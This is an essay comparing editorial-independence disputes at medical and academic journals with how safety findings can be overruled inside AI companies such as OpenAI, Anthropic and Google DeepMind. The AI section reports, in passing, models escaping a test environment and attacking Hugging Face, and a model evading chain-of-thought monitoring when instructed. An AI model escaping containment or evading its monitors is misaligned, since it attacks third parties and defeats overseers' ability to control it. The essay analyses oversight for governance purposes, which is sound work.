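A learned society that doesn't own a journal can add to the pressure on its owner. After Elsevier declined to renew Hervé Moulin's contract at *Games and Economic Behavior*, six editors and nearly 60 advisory editors resigned. The Game Theory Society then ended its association with the journal from 15 November, as Retraction Watch's *Game theory society yanks support for journal* (2026) reported. The society objected to the decision about Moulin and to Elsevier's search for new editors without involving the existing board.

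The *Diabetes Care* editors stopped work without resigning. Some of the boycott's supporters told reporters that they wanted to force reform from inside an association whose mission they still believed in. A boycott also puts the owner in an awkward position, because it can't replace the editors without dismissing them. But the boycotters depend on the owner to tell authors what is happening, and the dispute over the notice showed how little control they had over what authors were told.

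The threat of a mass resignation may do more good before an owner dismisses an editor than the resignations do afterwards, because expecting to lose the whole board gives the owner a reason to reconsider.

### What owners can say for themselves

Editors wrote many of the accounts of these disputes. Hoey described his own dismissal, Van Der Weyden edited another association's journal, and Abbasi edits the *BMJ*. Editors are good at making a case in print and share an interest in editors' job security, so the owners' arguments deserve more attention than they usually get in this literature.

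Legal responsibility is probably the most serious objection to giving editors full authority over content. If a journal libels somebody, that person can sue the owner, and the owner's members or shareholders bear the loss even though the editor decided what to publish.

The *Journal of Architectural Education* shows that such worries can be real. Its owner, the Association of Collegiate Schools of Architecture (ACSA), cancelled an issue on Palestine in February 2025 and dismissed the interim executive editor, McLain Clutter. In a report to members, ACSA (2025) cited legal and financial threats. According to ACSA's *JAE 79-2 Background*, Clutter himself had asked the association in January to list some editorial board members as "on leave" on its website, to protect them from possible investigation or deportation. ACSA's board took this as evidence that the issue's call for papers had put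 people connected with the journal in danger. That concern is hard to dismiss as a pretext, because Clutter shared it.

Critics explained the events differently. The Middle East Studies Association blamed pressure from outside political groups in its *Letter to the American Council of Schools of Architecture* (2025), and Clutter said he had lost his job for opposing the cancellation. All 20 members of the editorial board resigned on 10 March. I think the cancellation and Clutter's dismissal need separate defences, though.

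Danger to contributors is a reason to delay or cancel an issue, but not to dismiss someone who argued against cancelling it, unless that person had also stopped cooperating or done the job badly.

Editors are sometimes slow, careless with money or unfair to authors, and if the owner could never remove them, everyone else would have to put up with it. The editors of *Criminology* resigned in 2025 over what they called an "unworkable relationship" with the executive board, after an analysis of the journal's review times. Authors who wait a year for a decision might well want an owner to step in. Hoey also accepted a financial limit, writing that an editor won't last long if the journal doesn't break even.

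Even Kassirer's committee, which was unsympathetic to the Canadian owner, accepted that publishers may dismiss an editor for a pattern of incompetence, misconduct or financial irresponsibility. It added that they should judge the editor's conduct by standards such as accuracy and fairness, not by whether it serves the association's aims. This rule is sensible, but the owner decides how to apply it, and an owner angry about an article may sincerely come to see its editor as incompetent.

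### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Lundberg's case is unusual because the owner openly objected to a particular paper, so people knew the reason and could argue about whether it was a good one. More often the owner gives a reason that would fit almost any departure, such as a "fresh approach" or the end of a contract.

Owners and editors sometimes disagree about whether a dismissal took place. Elsevier says it offered Paul Nevai, editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Approximation Theory*, a one-year extension while it looked for successors, but that the talks failed. Nevai says he had stayed on as an associate editor and that the company in effect fired him from that role through an email reassigning four articles. Elsevier says he never formally had the role. Retraction Watch's *45 editors resign from math journal* (2026) gives both accounts.

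A vague reason for firing an editor doesn't prove bad faith, because an owner with a good reason can be vague too. Hoey wrote that the association fired him "without cause", which in employment law usually means that the employer alleges no misconduct and pays compensation instead. An employer may also keep quiet about real failings to protect the editor's reputation or avoid a lawsuit.

That leaves timing, which is less conclusive than it looks. Take an editor who has served for 120 months and loses the job within three months of a public clash. If the owner had picked the month at random, the chance of its falling in that period would be 3 in 120, or 2.5%. Suppose that a retaliating owner would act within that period 80% of the time. Someone who started out thinking retaliation only 10% likely should now put it at about 78%:

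(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.025) ≈ 0.78

But owners don't time dismissals at random. Morris said that ten years was long enough, and Hoey was close to his tenth anniversary. If the association did reconsider its editors around then, the chance of an innocent dismissal in those three months might be 50% rather than 2.5%, and the same calculation would give only about 15%. All these figures except the lengths of time are invented, but they show how much the result depends on what the owner would have done anyway.

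Two other details make the Canadian case look more like retaliation than the timing alone would suggest. Morris had no permanent successor ready and said the association would now begin a search. He also dismissed the senior deputy, who could have kept the journal running in the meantime. An owner planning an orderly change after ten years would probably have avoided both. The case would look less like retaliation if the association had produced a critical performance review, or minutes about replacing Hoey, from before the Plan B investigation began.

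## Which safeguards did journals adopt, and did they hold?

Outsiders would have to guess less about why an editor was dismissed if the owner first had to justify the decision to someone independent. The ICMJE now recommends this to medical journal owners, in a longer set of rules that addresses many of the problems in the disputes above.

### The written rules

Owners still appoint and dismiss editors under these rules, but they should dismiss only for "substantial reasons". ICMJE gives four examples: scientific misconduct, poor performance on mutually agreed measures, behaviour incompatible with a position of trust, and disagreement with the journal's long-term editorial direction. A panel of independent experts should evaluate the editor first, so that a few executives don't decide alone. ICMJE considers the panel especially necessary for dismissals because an editor's job often involves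 challenging the status quo, sometimes against the owner's interests.

The owner should also give a new editor a contract that sets out the editor's authority and how the two sides will resolve conflicts. The most important part of that authority is editorial freedom, as the World Association of Medical Editors defines it. ICMJE says the editor should also have the final say over advertisements and the use of the journal's name, the issue that had divided Kassirer and the Massachusetts Medical Society.

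Owners should arrange insurance and legal advice in case somebody sues over an article. This partly answers the objection that the owner has to pay if an editor publishes a libel. Editors should also have direct access to the highest level of ownership, without going through a manager. In Davis and Müllner's 1999 survey, however, only 10 of the 33 editors reported solely to the association's board. Of the 27 journals without their own lawyer, 23 used the association's, who would have a conflict of interest if the editor were in a dispute with the association.

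The ICMJE makes editors and their organisations responsible for telling doctors, academics and the public about major violations of editorial freedom.

### How much does "editorial direction" give back to the owner?

Most of these rules limit the owner, but the exception for long-term editorial direction gives the owner back some power. How much depends on who defines that direction, which ICMJE does not specify.

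Under the rules, the society of surgeons could not dismiss its editor for printing the trial that embarrassed its members. If the editor printed three such trials a year for five years, the rules would protect each of the 15 decisions. But together they would look a lot like an editorial direction, and the society may dismiss an editor over the journal's editorial direction.

Dropping the exception entirely would also cause problems. If the editor gradually turned a surgical journal into one about health policy, the surgeons who pay for it could fairly complain, even if every article were excellent.

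Several of the owners in the earlier disputes could have used the phrase. It would easily cover the "irreconcilable differences" that the Canadian Medical Association cited after dismissing Hoey, and Wiley's quarrel with Goodin over how many articles to publish. It fits Lundberg's dismissal less well because the American Medical Association publicly objected to one paper, but if its chief executive had been better advised, he might have mentioned only his falling confidence in Lundberg.

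The word "long-term" gives editors some protection, because an owner who had no complaint on record before an unwelcome article appeared would struggle to show a long-standing disagreement. The panel of experts gives them more, as long as its members feel free to disbelieve the owner. If the owner wrote the journal's direction into the editor's contract, the panel could compare what the editor had agreed to with what the journal had printed. ICMJE asks for a contract but doesn't ask that it state the journal's direction.

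The rules don't directly address an owner who lets an editor's contract run out. According to Retraction Watch, Elsevier told Hervé Moulin in late July 2026 that a six-year tenure as editor of *Games and Economic Behavior* would end in December. ICMJE's recommendations are for medical journals, but the owner of a medical journal could do the same and truthfully say it had dismissed nobody. An editor might reply that renewing a contract counts as an appointment, for which ICMJE also recommends an independent evaluation, but the owner could easily read the rule differently.

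### The committee at *JAMA*

ICMJE can only recommend an independent panel. The American Medical Association had already created a permanent one, the Journal Oversight Committee, after dismissing Lundberg.

Caplan and Sibbald (1999), in *Editors discuss Lundberg firing as CMAJ hosts meeting*, describe the body's seven members. One came from the association's senior management and one was an outside publishing expert. The other five represented scientists, editors, peer reviewers, contributors and doctors. Caplan and Sibbald don't report who chooses the members, and any chosen by the owner may hesitate to oppose it.

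The committee evaluates the editor's performance and acts as a buffer between the editor and the association's managers. It also votes on any proposal to dismiss the editor, and at least two-thirds of the association's board must then approve the dismissal. On a board of 21, eight members could block a dismissal, compared with 11 under a simple majority rule. The editor answers to the association only on business and administration.

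Some prominent editors thought the plan would backfire. When ICMJE's members met in Ottawa in May 1999, Marcia Angell of *The New England Journal of Medicine* argued that spelling out the relationship between owner and editor made a firing more likely, and that "the biggest protection here is vagueness". Her argument has some merit, because an owner can follow a written procedure to dismiss an editor and choose an allegation from a list of acceptable reasons. But vagueness did not protect her own editor-in-chief, Kassirer. He lost his job two months later, and Angell succeeded him. Davis and Müllner report that the Massachusetts Medical Society explicitly promised the next editor it appointed complete authority over the journal's content and over the use of its name and logo.

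In February 2021, a *JAMA* deputy editor hosted a podcast for the journal that questioned whether structural racism existed in medicine, and the journal promoted it with a tweet that began "No physician is racist". Many doctors were appalled. The *JAMA* committee opened an investigation and in March put the editor-in-chief, Howard Bauchner, on leave (Tanner, *Editor sidelined after medical journal racism podcast outcry*, 2021). The committee said that the leave "neither implicates nor exonerates individuals" (quoted in MDedge, *Top JAMA editor on leave amid podcast investigation*). In June, after the internal review, Bauchner agreed to step down (Times Higher Education, *Editor-in-chief leaves JAMA after journal's racism denials*, 2021). He said that he had neither made the podcast nor seen the tweet, but that as editor-in-chief he was responsible for both.

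The committee's founders had mainly worried about an owner attacking an editor, but in this case the committee investigated an editor after outside complaints. Evaluating the editor is part of its job, and an inquiry by such a committee is closer to what ICMJE recommends than a decision by a few executives. An editor might still worry that the body meant to protect editorial freedom had suspended somebody over something the journal published.

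Bauchner's resignation also meant that nobody had to vote on dismissing him. Bauman's *Following Colleague's Comments on Racism, 'JAMA' Editor's Resignation Came With $500,000 Payout* cites a tax filing showing that the American Medical Association gave Bauchner $496,934 in separation payments in 2021, about half his base pay for the previous year. The payment doesn't show that the association pushed him out, but it shows how an owner and an editor can agree on a departure without using the two-thirds rule. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether the committee could save an editor whom the association wanted to remove.

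### The first Canadian committee

*CMAJ* already had an oversight committee when the Canadian Medical Association dismissed Hoey in 2006, but the committee did very little for him.

Kassirer's inquiry for the editorial board found that the oversight committee had no chair for at least its first year, and then got one from the medical association's board. The association's president-elect sat on the committee for several months, and the owner seemed to decide when it met and what it discussed. After the clash over the Plan B article in December 2005, the editors asked the committee to help restore their independence. They heard nothing until late January, when it asked them for more information about how they ran the news department. In February, days before the dismissals, the committee turned down a request for an emergency meeting about the story on the health minister.

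The inquiry also blamed the editors, because they changed the Plan B article under pressure and went to the committee only afterwards. But their lack of faith in the committee was understandable. The Scientist's *Editorial revolt continues at CMAJ* reports that after the dismissals, the editorial board asked the association to dissolve the committee.

Choi's ten principles would have strengthened the committee instead. Four of its five members would have been doctors, editors, authors or reviewers. The fifth would have been an elected official of the association, who could not be the chair. The association's board could have appointed only people the committee nominated, and would have needed a two-thirds vote to remove a member.

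### The Pound panel

A few months after rejecting Choi's principles, the association accepted many of the same ideas from its own review panel. Richard Pound, a Montreal lawyer, chaired the panel in place of the former chief justice the association had first named. According to The Scientist, the panel's eight members included Catherine DeAngelis, the editor of *JAMA*, who worked under the American committee.

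The panel reported on 14 July 2006, and the association accepted all 25 of its recommendations, as *CMAJ* reported. The first called for the association to take the journal back from the for-profit subsidiary that had bought it in January 2005. The panel also wanted a much stronger and more independent oversight committee to handle disputes between the editor and the owner. The association's board would decide any dispute the committee couldn't settle, but was supposed to defer to the committee's recommendations. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Canadian Medical Association Accepts Plan to Assure Journal's Editorial Independence* adds that editors were to be protected from dismissal without cause. Under the committee's terms of reference, the association could dismiss an editor only by a two-thirds vote of its board, after seeking the committee's advice.

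The new committee had the outside expertise that the old one lacked. By 2016 its members included a journalism professor, a rural doctor who had founded a journal, a clinical researcher and a former medical school dean who had served on Pound's panel. Kassirer had joined in 2014.

But the owner began undoing the arrangement well before it dismissed anybody. In late 2014 the association moved the journal into a new commercial subsidiary, first called NewCo and later Joule, which reversed Pound's first recommendation. In *A Canadian purge*, Kassirer recalls learning at his first committee meeting about the move and that the editor would report to the subsidiary's chief executive. The committee spent much of the next two years warning the association against the change.

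### The dismissals of 2016

On 29 February 2016, the association's board dismissed the editor-in-chief, John Fletcher, who had held the post for four years. It disbanded the oversight committee at the same time, and the members found out on a conference call.

The board made the decision, so it may well have had the two-thirds majority that the rules required. A two-thirds rule protects an editor only when the board is divided. But the board did not ask the committee for advice, which the rules also required.

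According to Kassirer, the association gave falling revenue and a declining reputation as its reasons. Its president, Cindy Forbes, told *CMAJ* the dismissals were part of an overhaul of the whole organisation, which wanted "new vision, new leadership" and a fresh start. Forbes and the past president, Chris Simpson, said the committee had become "redundant" because the editor would now report directly to the board on editorial independence. Simpson said the committee's members agreed. Its chair, John Wootton, denied this and pointed out that the editor already had access to the board.

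This dispute was about the journal's finances and standing, not a suppressed article, so the owner had a better case than in 2006. Kassirer accepted that advertising income had fallen across medical journals and that an owner can have good reasons to dismiss an editor, but he thought the association had expected excellent work on far too small a budget. The committee's outside members argued that most causes of the journal's decline in submissions and citations arose before Fletcher became editor. They weren't neutral, since the association had just dismissed them too.

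The association had an independent panel that included a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The association abolished the panel instead of asking it to compare the journal's figures from before and after Fletcher's appointment and assess whether any editor could have done better on the same budget. This was the one step that might have persuaded outsiders that dismissing Fletcher was right, even if it was.

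### What replaced the committee

The association set up a task force under Simpson to plan the journal's future, with members including the interim editor, Diane Kelsall, and a member of the subsidiary's board. The association and its subsidiary approved the resulting ten-member Governance Council in May 2017, according to CMAJ's *Journal Oversight*. The council includes a clinician, an academic physician, an editor and a publishing expert. Three other members represent the two boards and the journal's editorial advisory board. The journal's editor, its publisher and the subsidiary's chief executive hold the remaining seats because of their jobs. The council reports to the subsidiary's board.

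CMAJ's *Appointment, Renewal and Removal of Council Members* and the policies issued with it give the council more influence over hiring an editor than over firing one. A hiring committee proposes a candidate for editor. Four of its five members come from the association or its subsidiary, but the council can refuse to ratify the committee's choice.

The council can only make a recommendation about a dismissal. The subsidiary's chief executive proposes the dismissal, gives the council the reasons and takes part in its closed discussion. The council may ask the editor for a statement but doesn't have to. A simple majority of the subsidiary's board can then dismiss the editor "for cause or without cause", if the association's board ratifies the decision. Pound's panel had wanted to rule out dismissal without cause, and the two-thirds requirement no longer applies. Everyone involved must keep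 the discussions confidential, which protects the editor's privacy but would make it harder for a council member to warn other researchers about an unjustified dismissal.

The rules favor the editor more in disputes over editorial independence. The editor decides whether a matter counts as one, and would normally take it to the council. If the council can't resolve it, the two sides can try mediation, which should take no more than 45 days. The subsidiary's board rules on anything still unresolved. The editor can appeal that ruling to the association's board or, in exceptional cases, go straight to the association's board. But the rules class the annual budget as a business matter, on which the subsidiary's chief executive has the final say. If the owner cut the news staff after an unwelcome investigation, the editor would first have to show that the cut was more than a budget decision.

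The council itself objected in early 2022, after the association put the journal's staff under its executive vice-president of communications. It warned that this was unusual for a scholarly journal and might later threaten the journal's independence. According to the Canadian Medical Association's *What is editorial independence?*, the association responded by reviewing its safeguards, teaching its staff and boards about editorial independence, and publishing that document. It kept the new reporting line, and the communications executive now also has a seat on the council. The document states that the association may not influence the journal's content and does not see articles before publication, apart from an occasional courtesy copy 24 hours ahead. It also confirms that managers must consult the council before dismissing an editor, roughly the rule the association broke in 2016.

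### Which safeguards could the owner remove?

The safeguards that failed in 2016 all depended on the association's continued consent. It had created the committee, approved the voting rule and taken back ownership of the journal, so it could reverse any of these decisions that became inconvenient. An AI company that set up a similar committee for its safety team could reverse that decision too.

A contract is harder to remove, because the owner can't change it alone and the editor can sue. But a dismissed editor usually gets money from it rather than the job back. That expense might make an association with a tight budget hesitate, but a large commercial publisher could easily afford it.

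The journal kept some control over its own pages even after the association removed its editor and the committee. *CMAJ*'s news report on the 2016 dismissals included Wootton's contradiction of Simpson and the outside committee members' accusation that the association had used "Orwellian logic". The association's own journal thus told readers that the association had broken its rules. This is only one article, published when many people were watching.

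Publicity also has the advantage that an owner can't abolish it. In both 2006 and 2016, the Canadian association set up a new body to oversee the journal after a public outcry, although it might have done so anyway. Neither outcry got the editor reinstated.

The *JAMA* committee lasted at least 22 years and survived a serious dispute, but that dispute never required it to oppose its owner. *CMAJ*'s two committees did have to oppose their owner, and both failed. Two failures are weak evidence about oversight committees in general. Even if such committees failed in only a third of disputes, two failures out of two would still happen one time in nine (1/3 × 1/3). Both *CMAJ* committees also had the same owner, the Canadian Medical Association, so the second failure may have had more to do with that owner than with committees in general.

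The successes are also harder to see. Kassirer writes that before the 2016 dismissals the committee had been negotiating with the association and the subsidiary's chief executive, hoping for a compromise. If those talks had worked, Fletcher would have kept the job and few people outside the journal would have heard about them.

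## Who can overrule the safety team inside an AI company?

The Canadian Medical Association dismissed its journal's editor in 2016 without consulting the oversight committee. Outsiders could tell that the association had broken its own rules because the rules named the committee. AI companies also publish rules for handling a dangerous test result, but some companies leave out who makes the decision.

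Suppose a tester finds that a new model can break into well-protected computer systems without human help. That finding has to pass through several people before it affects the release, and any of them could decide it matters less than the tester thinks.

### OpenAI

At OpenAI, safety findings go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different departments. Executives can reject the group's advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions.

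Everyone in the advisory group works for OpenAI, so the executives who receive its advice also have power over its members' careers. In April 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group and that the chair would rotate every year. The company wanted the rotation to balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". But a chair who will soon return to an ordinary job under the same executives has a reason to be careful about opposing them. Davis and Müllner had the same worry about journal editors on short terms. OpenAI's framework did not identify the group's other members.

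The board committee is the only body in this structure that can overrule the executives. It has the authority to delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved (OpenAI, 2025). It has become more independent since OpenAI created it in May 2024, when its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several senior employees. That September, the company announced that Altman had left and that Zico Kolter, a computer science professor on the board, would chair it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, places the committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. But the committee can delay a release only over concerns that reach it, and the people who first notice a problem work several levels below.

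Since July 2026, OpenAI's safety teams have reported to Mia Glaese, the Vice President of Research and Safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, runs the teams that test for catastrophic risks. A tester's finding can therefore reach the executives through the advisory group or through Jain and Glaese. Glaese, who is responsible for both research and safety, has to weigh a delay for safety against the research it would hold up.

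OpenAI put a real finding through this system in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and some expert assessments. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never before paused AI development over safety.

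The test result was only one reason for the pause. Earlier that summer, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week pause to that incident. So OpenAI might have paused training even if Astra had scored lower.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and declared its new safeguards sufficient. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their "chain of thought", the reasoning they write out before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes evaded this monitoring when testers instructed it to, and that it was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote. These results were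 worrying but did not prevent the release. OpenAI said it took the trend seriously, but pointed out that Astra was less likely overall to break safety restrictions.

Somebody had to judge that the second fact outweighed the first. OpenAI's August and September posts about the pause attribute every decision to "we", so readers can't tell whether the advisory group asked for the pause, whether the executives went further than its advice, or whether the board committee took any part.

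OpenAI is more specific about who can stop a single piece of work. Software now monitors the company's most capable models during training and testing. If it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Running out of time therefore favours caution, unlike before a launch. This gives fairly junior people real authority, but only over one task at a time and not over whether the company sells the model.

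### Anthropic

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can overrule the experts. The officer, a member of Anthropic's staff, approves decisions to develop or release models, interprets the safety policy and makes sure the work required by the policy gets enough resources. Anthropic has no published rule for disagreements between the two. The officer presumably works under the chief executive, so disagreeing openly would put the officer in a difficult position.

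The experts' objections also reach people other than the two who can reject them. After approving a risk report, the chief executive and the officer must send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with the feedback from colleagues inside the company. At least 200 employees also receive the final report without redactions. Quite a few people could therefore notice if the executives had dismissed a serious warning.

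But the board and the Trust normally receive the report only after the decision. They must approve a decision to go ahead only when a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in it. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models already impose much of it. A company could use such an argument to justify releasing something it considers dangerous, so it makes sense to ask more people to agree. GovAI points out that the reports also let Anthropic signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptably high, even while it goes ahead.

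Suppose the tester's finding about break-ins divides the company. Under the rule, the chief executive and the officer need approval from the board and the Trust if they accept that the danger is high but argue that a competitor already sells a similar model. If they decide instead that Anthropic's safeguards have made the danger low, they can approve the report alone, even though this may well be the conclusion the tester disputes. The officer also interprets the policy, and so would probably have the first say on whether a marginal risk argument played a "major" role.

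The Trust has more influence over who runs the company than over any one release. Anthropic designed it to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and announced in 2023 that the trustees would elect a majority of the board within four years. The board chose the first trustees. Directors can replace a chief executive who ignores the safety staff, but that would take much longer than a product launch. The Trust can act more quickly by requesting an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the reviewers it chooses.

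In the week OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic saw no need to pause its own most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The difference doesn't show that either company's structure is stricter, because they were judging different models and only OpenAI's had attacked Hugging Face.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

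Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the testing in detail but includes little about the people involved. Testers run "early warning evaluations", which are meant to show when a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability. If a result crosses an alert threshold, staff assess how close the model is to that level and plan a response, sometimes with outside experts. The response may include moving the threshold if they judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level. A model that has reached that level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough. Google can then release the model once "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk.

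The framework's governance section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for passing problems upwards, but names no committee or post. In its annual report on responsible AI, Google (2026) does name the body that approves model releases, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum. A tester whose warning the forum rejected would need to know who appoints its members and who can reverse its decisions, but the framework specifies neither. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section "thin" and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. Google may have a good procedure that it doesn't publish, but if it departed from that procedure, nobody outside the company could identify the rule it had broken.

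METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety frameworks, including Meta and xAI, the company that became SpaceX's AI division. A company can publish such a framework without making clear who has the last word on a release, as Google's example shows.

### Who can rewrite the rules?

A company can also get around its safety team by changing the standard the team applies. *CMAJ*'s owner did something similar when it moved the journal into a new subsidiary.

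At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the safety policy. The board has to approve them after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic publishes a record of what changed. It issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026.

OpenAI's board committee has a weaker role in changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document that explains how the company meets its legal obligations. The advisory group, the head of safety systems and several other senior people can propose changes. The legal department oversees the process, and the company presents important changes to the committee "for oversight" rather than for approval. At Google, "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" review each new version.

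In August 2026, while Astra's largest training run was on hold, OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it had rated the model Critical. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered the old version, written largely in December 2023, out of date for models that can hack on their own. That is a good reason to revise it, and the company said it wanted broader safeguards, not looser ones. Even with good intentions, though, a company that rewrites its rules while applying them to a valuable product has a conflict of interest.

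### How OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams

OpenAI has also changed who does the safety work, several times in just over two years.

In 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The company dissolved the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders left. Obsolete cites a Fortune report that the team never received the computing power. If that is true, breaking the promise may have mattered as much as closing the team.

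OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI that matches people at most tasks. OpenAI disbanded the team in October 2024, when its leader resigned, and moved the staff to other departments. It disbanded a third group, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after 16 months and gave that group's leader the title "chief futurist".

OpenAI merged safety and research in July 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Glaese, as the head of safety systems was leaving. According to TNW, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

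People disagree about what happened next to the Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to assess catastrophic risks. Under the first version of the safety framework, the team was to evaluate models, forecast dangers and report regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its subject areas, with biological and cyber risks assigned to different people. The team's leader had moved to a narrower job studying AI systems that improve themselves.

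An OpenAI spokesperson rejected this account, telling TNW on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. TNW added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

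Both accounts describe specialists who each lead work on one kind of risk, but they disagree about whether those specialists still form a team. This matters mainly because somebody has to put the separate findings together. In its original article, TNW worried that no single team still had an overall view of the risks. If OpenAI is right, Jain at least receives all the findings.

The change may also have been smaller than it looked from the headlines, because OpenAI had told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams already shared the preparedness work. But the company still listed a "Head of Preparedness" in May 2026 among those who could propose changes to its governance framework. The post has not been stable. The Information reported in 2024 that OpenAI had moved the team's first leader to other research. The successor stepped down within a year.

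Each of these reorganisations gives OpenAI's executives another chance to choose who leads the safety work and whom that person answers to. It also makes broken commitments harder to trace, because the team that received the promise may no longer exist. The reorganisations don't prove that OpenAI wanted less safety work, since fast-growing companies reorganise often and some of the people kept doing similar work under new managers.

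### Should the safety team sit inside research?

Chen argued in the memo that safety work should be integrated and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A safety team that first sees a finished model can recommend filters, restricted access or a delay, but one that works alongside the researchers can also influence what the model learns from and how the training rewards it.

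Astra is a good example of why early influence matters. OpenAI credits the model's better behaviour partly to its choice of training data and to more careful grading during reinforcement learning. Nobody could have changed either in the week before launch. But OpenAI was already testing Astra in early August, so it had almost certainly chosen the original training data before the July merger. Safety staff apparently didn't need to report to a research executive to have an early influence.

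According to TNW, another argument for splitting up a central team is that the company can file warnings with it and then forget them. The people who write the assessments may not know the engineers who could fix the problem. Many companies have moved security specialists into product teams for this reason.

Critics of the merger think a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product. Suppose the head of safety wants another month of tests and the researchers want to launch. If the two groups have separate bosses, the disagreement probably goes to the chief executive, and both sides have to explain themselves. If they share a boss, that person can settle it, and executives higher up may never hear that the safety team asked for another month. For much the same reason, the ICMJE wants journal editors to have direct access to the highest level of ownership.

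Which argument is stronger depends a lot on what kind of problems the models have. As a rough example with invented numbers, say an integrated team notices 80% of serious problems in time but gets a needed delay only 30% of the time. A separate team notices only 50% but gets a needed delay 70% of the time. Either team can fix anything it notices that doesn't require a delay.

If 40% of the problems require a delay, the integrated team deals with about 58% of all problems and the separate team with 44%:

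0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.58

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.44

If 90% of problems require a delay, the integrated team deals with only about 30% of all problems, and the separate team with about 37%. The two teams do equally well when about 73% require a delay. The calculation ignores how serious each problem is. This omission probably makes integration look better than it is, because the worst problems may take the longest to fix.

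A company could also try to get both benefits by placing testers among the researchers, letting them take a disagreement straight to a board committee, and protecting anyone who does so. OpenAI has parts of this arrangement. Its advisory group is outside the ordinary reporting line, and its board committee can delay a release. It's less clear whether a tester could reach that committee if Glaese and the other executives objected.

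### What evidence would settle it?

OpenAI delayed two releases in the months after the merger, which critics of integration have to explain. The first was Astra. On 28 September the company announced it would also hold back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns its own researchers had raised. The new model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised actions. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026).

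This is evidence that a safety team inside research can still get a delay, but OpenAI was under a lot of outside pressure, which makes the evidence weaker. The Astra delay followed the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI announced the second delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Even a team without much power might get its way when the whole company wants to look careful. A delay would be stronger evidence if it came when OpenAI was under little outside pressure and a competitor was about to launch.

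Outsiders also hear only about the times when OpenAI held a model back, not about the times when safety staff asked for a delay and didn't get one. Two delays would be impressive if staff had asked for only two, but not if they had asked for twenty.

The most useful evidence would be a log of serious concerns, recording when each was raised, what the person asked for, who decided and what happened. If concerns came up earlier in training after July 2026, and researchers changed the model in response, that would support integration. Critics would have a better case if requests for delay had become rarer while test results were just as worrying, or if more requests had stopped with a research manager without reaching the advisory group. The company could publish the totals without revealing anything dangerous. OpenAI has begun to admit outside testers under the pilot described in its *Our first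 phase of embedded assessments*, and they might be able to check such a log if the company let them see it.

It would also help to know how often executives reject the advisory group's advice, and whether the board committee has ever used its power to delay a release. If executives have never rejected any advice, they may respect the group, or the group may recommend only what it expects them to accept. The log would help distinguish these explanations, because it would show what the testers wanted before the group softened their requests.

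In August, TNW proposed the simpler test of seeing whether OpenAI would announce its next pause or someone else would discover it. The result was unclear because OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, but The Wall Street Journal reported it first.

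## What happened when AI companies and their safety staff clashed?

OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own researchers' concerns. Three days later, it dismissed three of its safety researchers. Together, these decisions make it hard to give a single verdict on whether OpenAI listens to its safety staff.

When a company and its testers clash, executives might suppress a finding, publish it and carry on as before, or remove the person who raised it. But a tester might also lose an argument and leave voluntarily, so a resignation alone doesn't show that anyone suppressed a finding.

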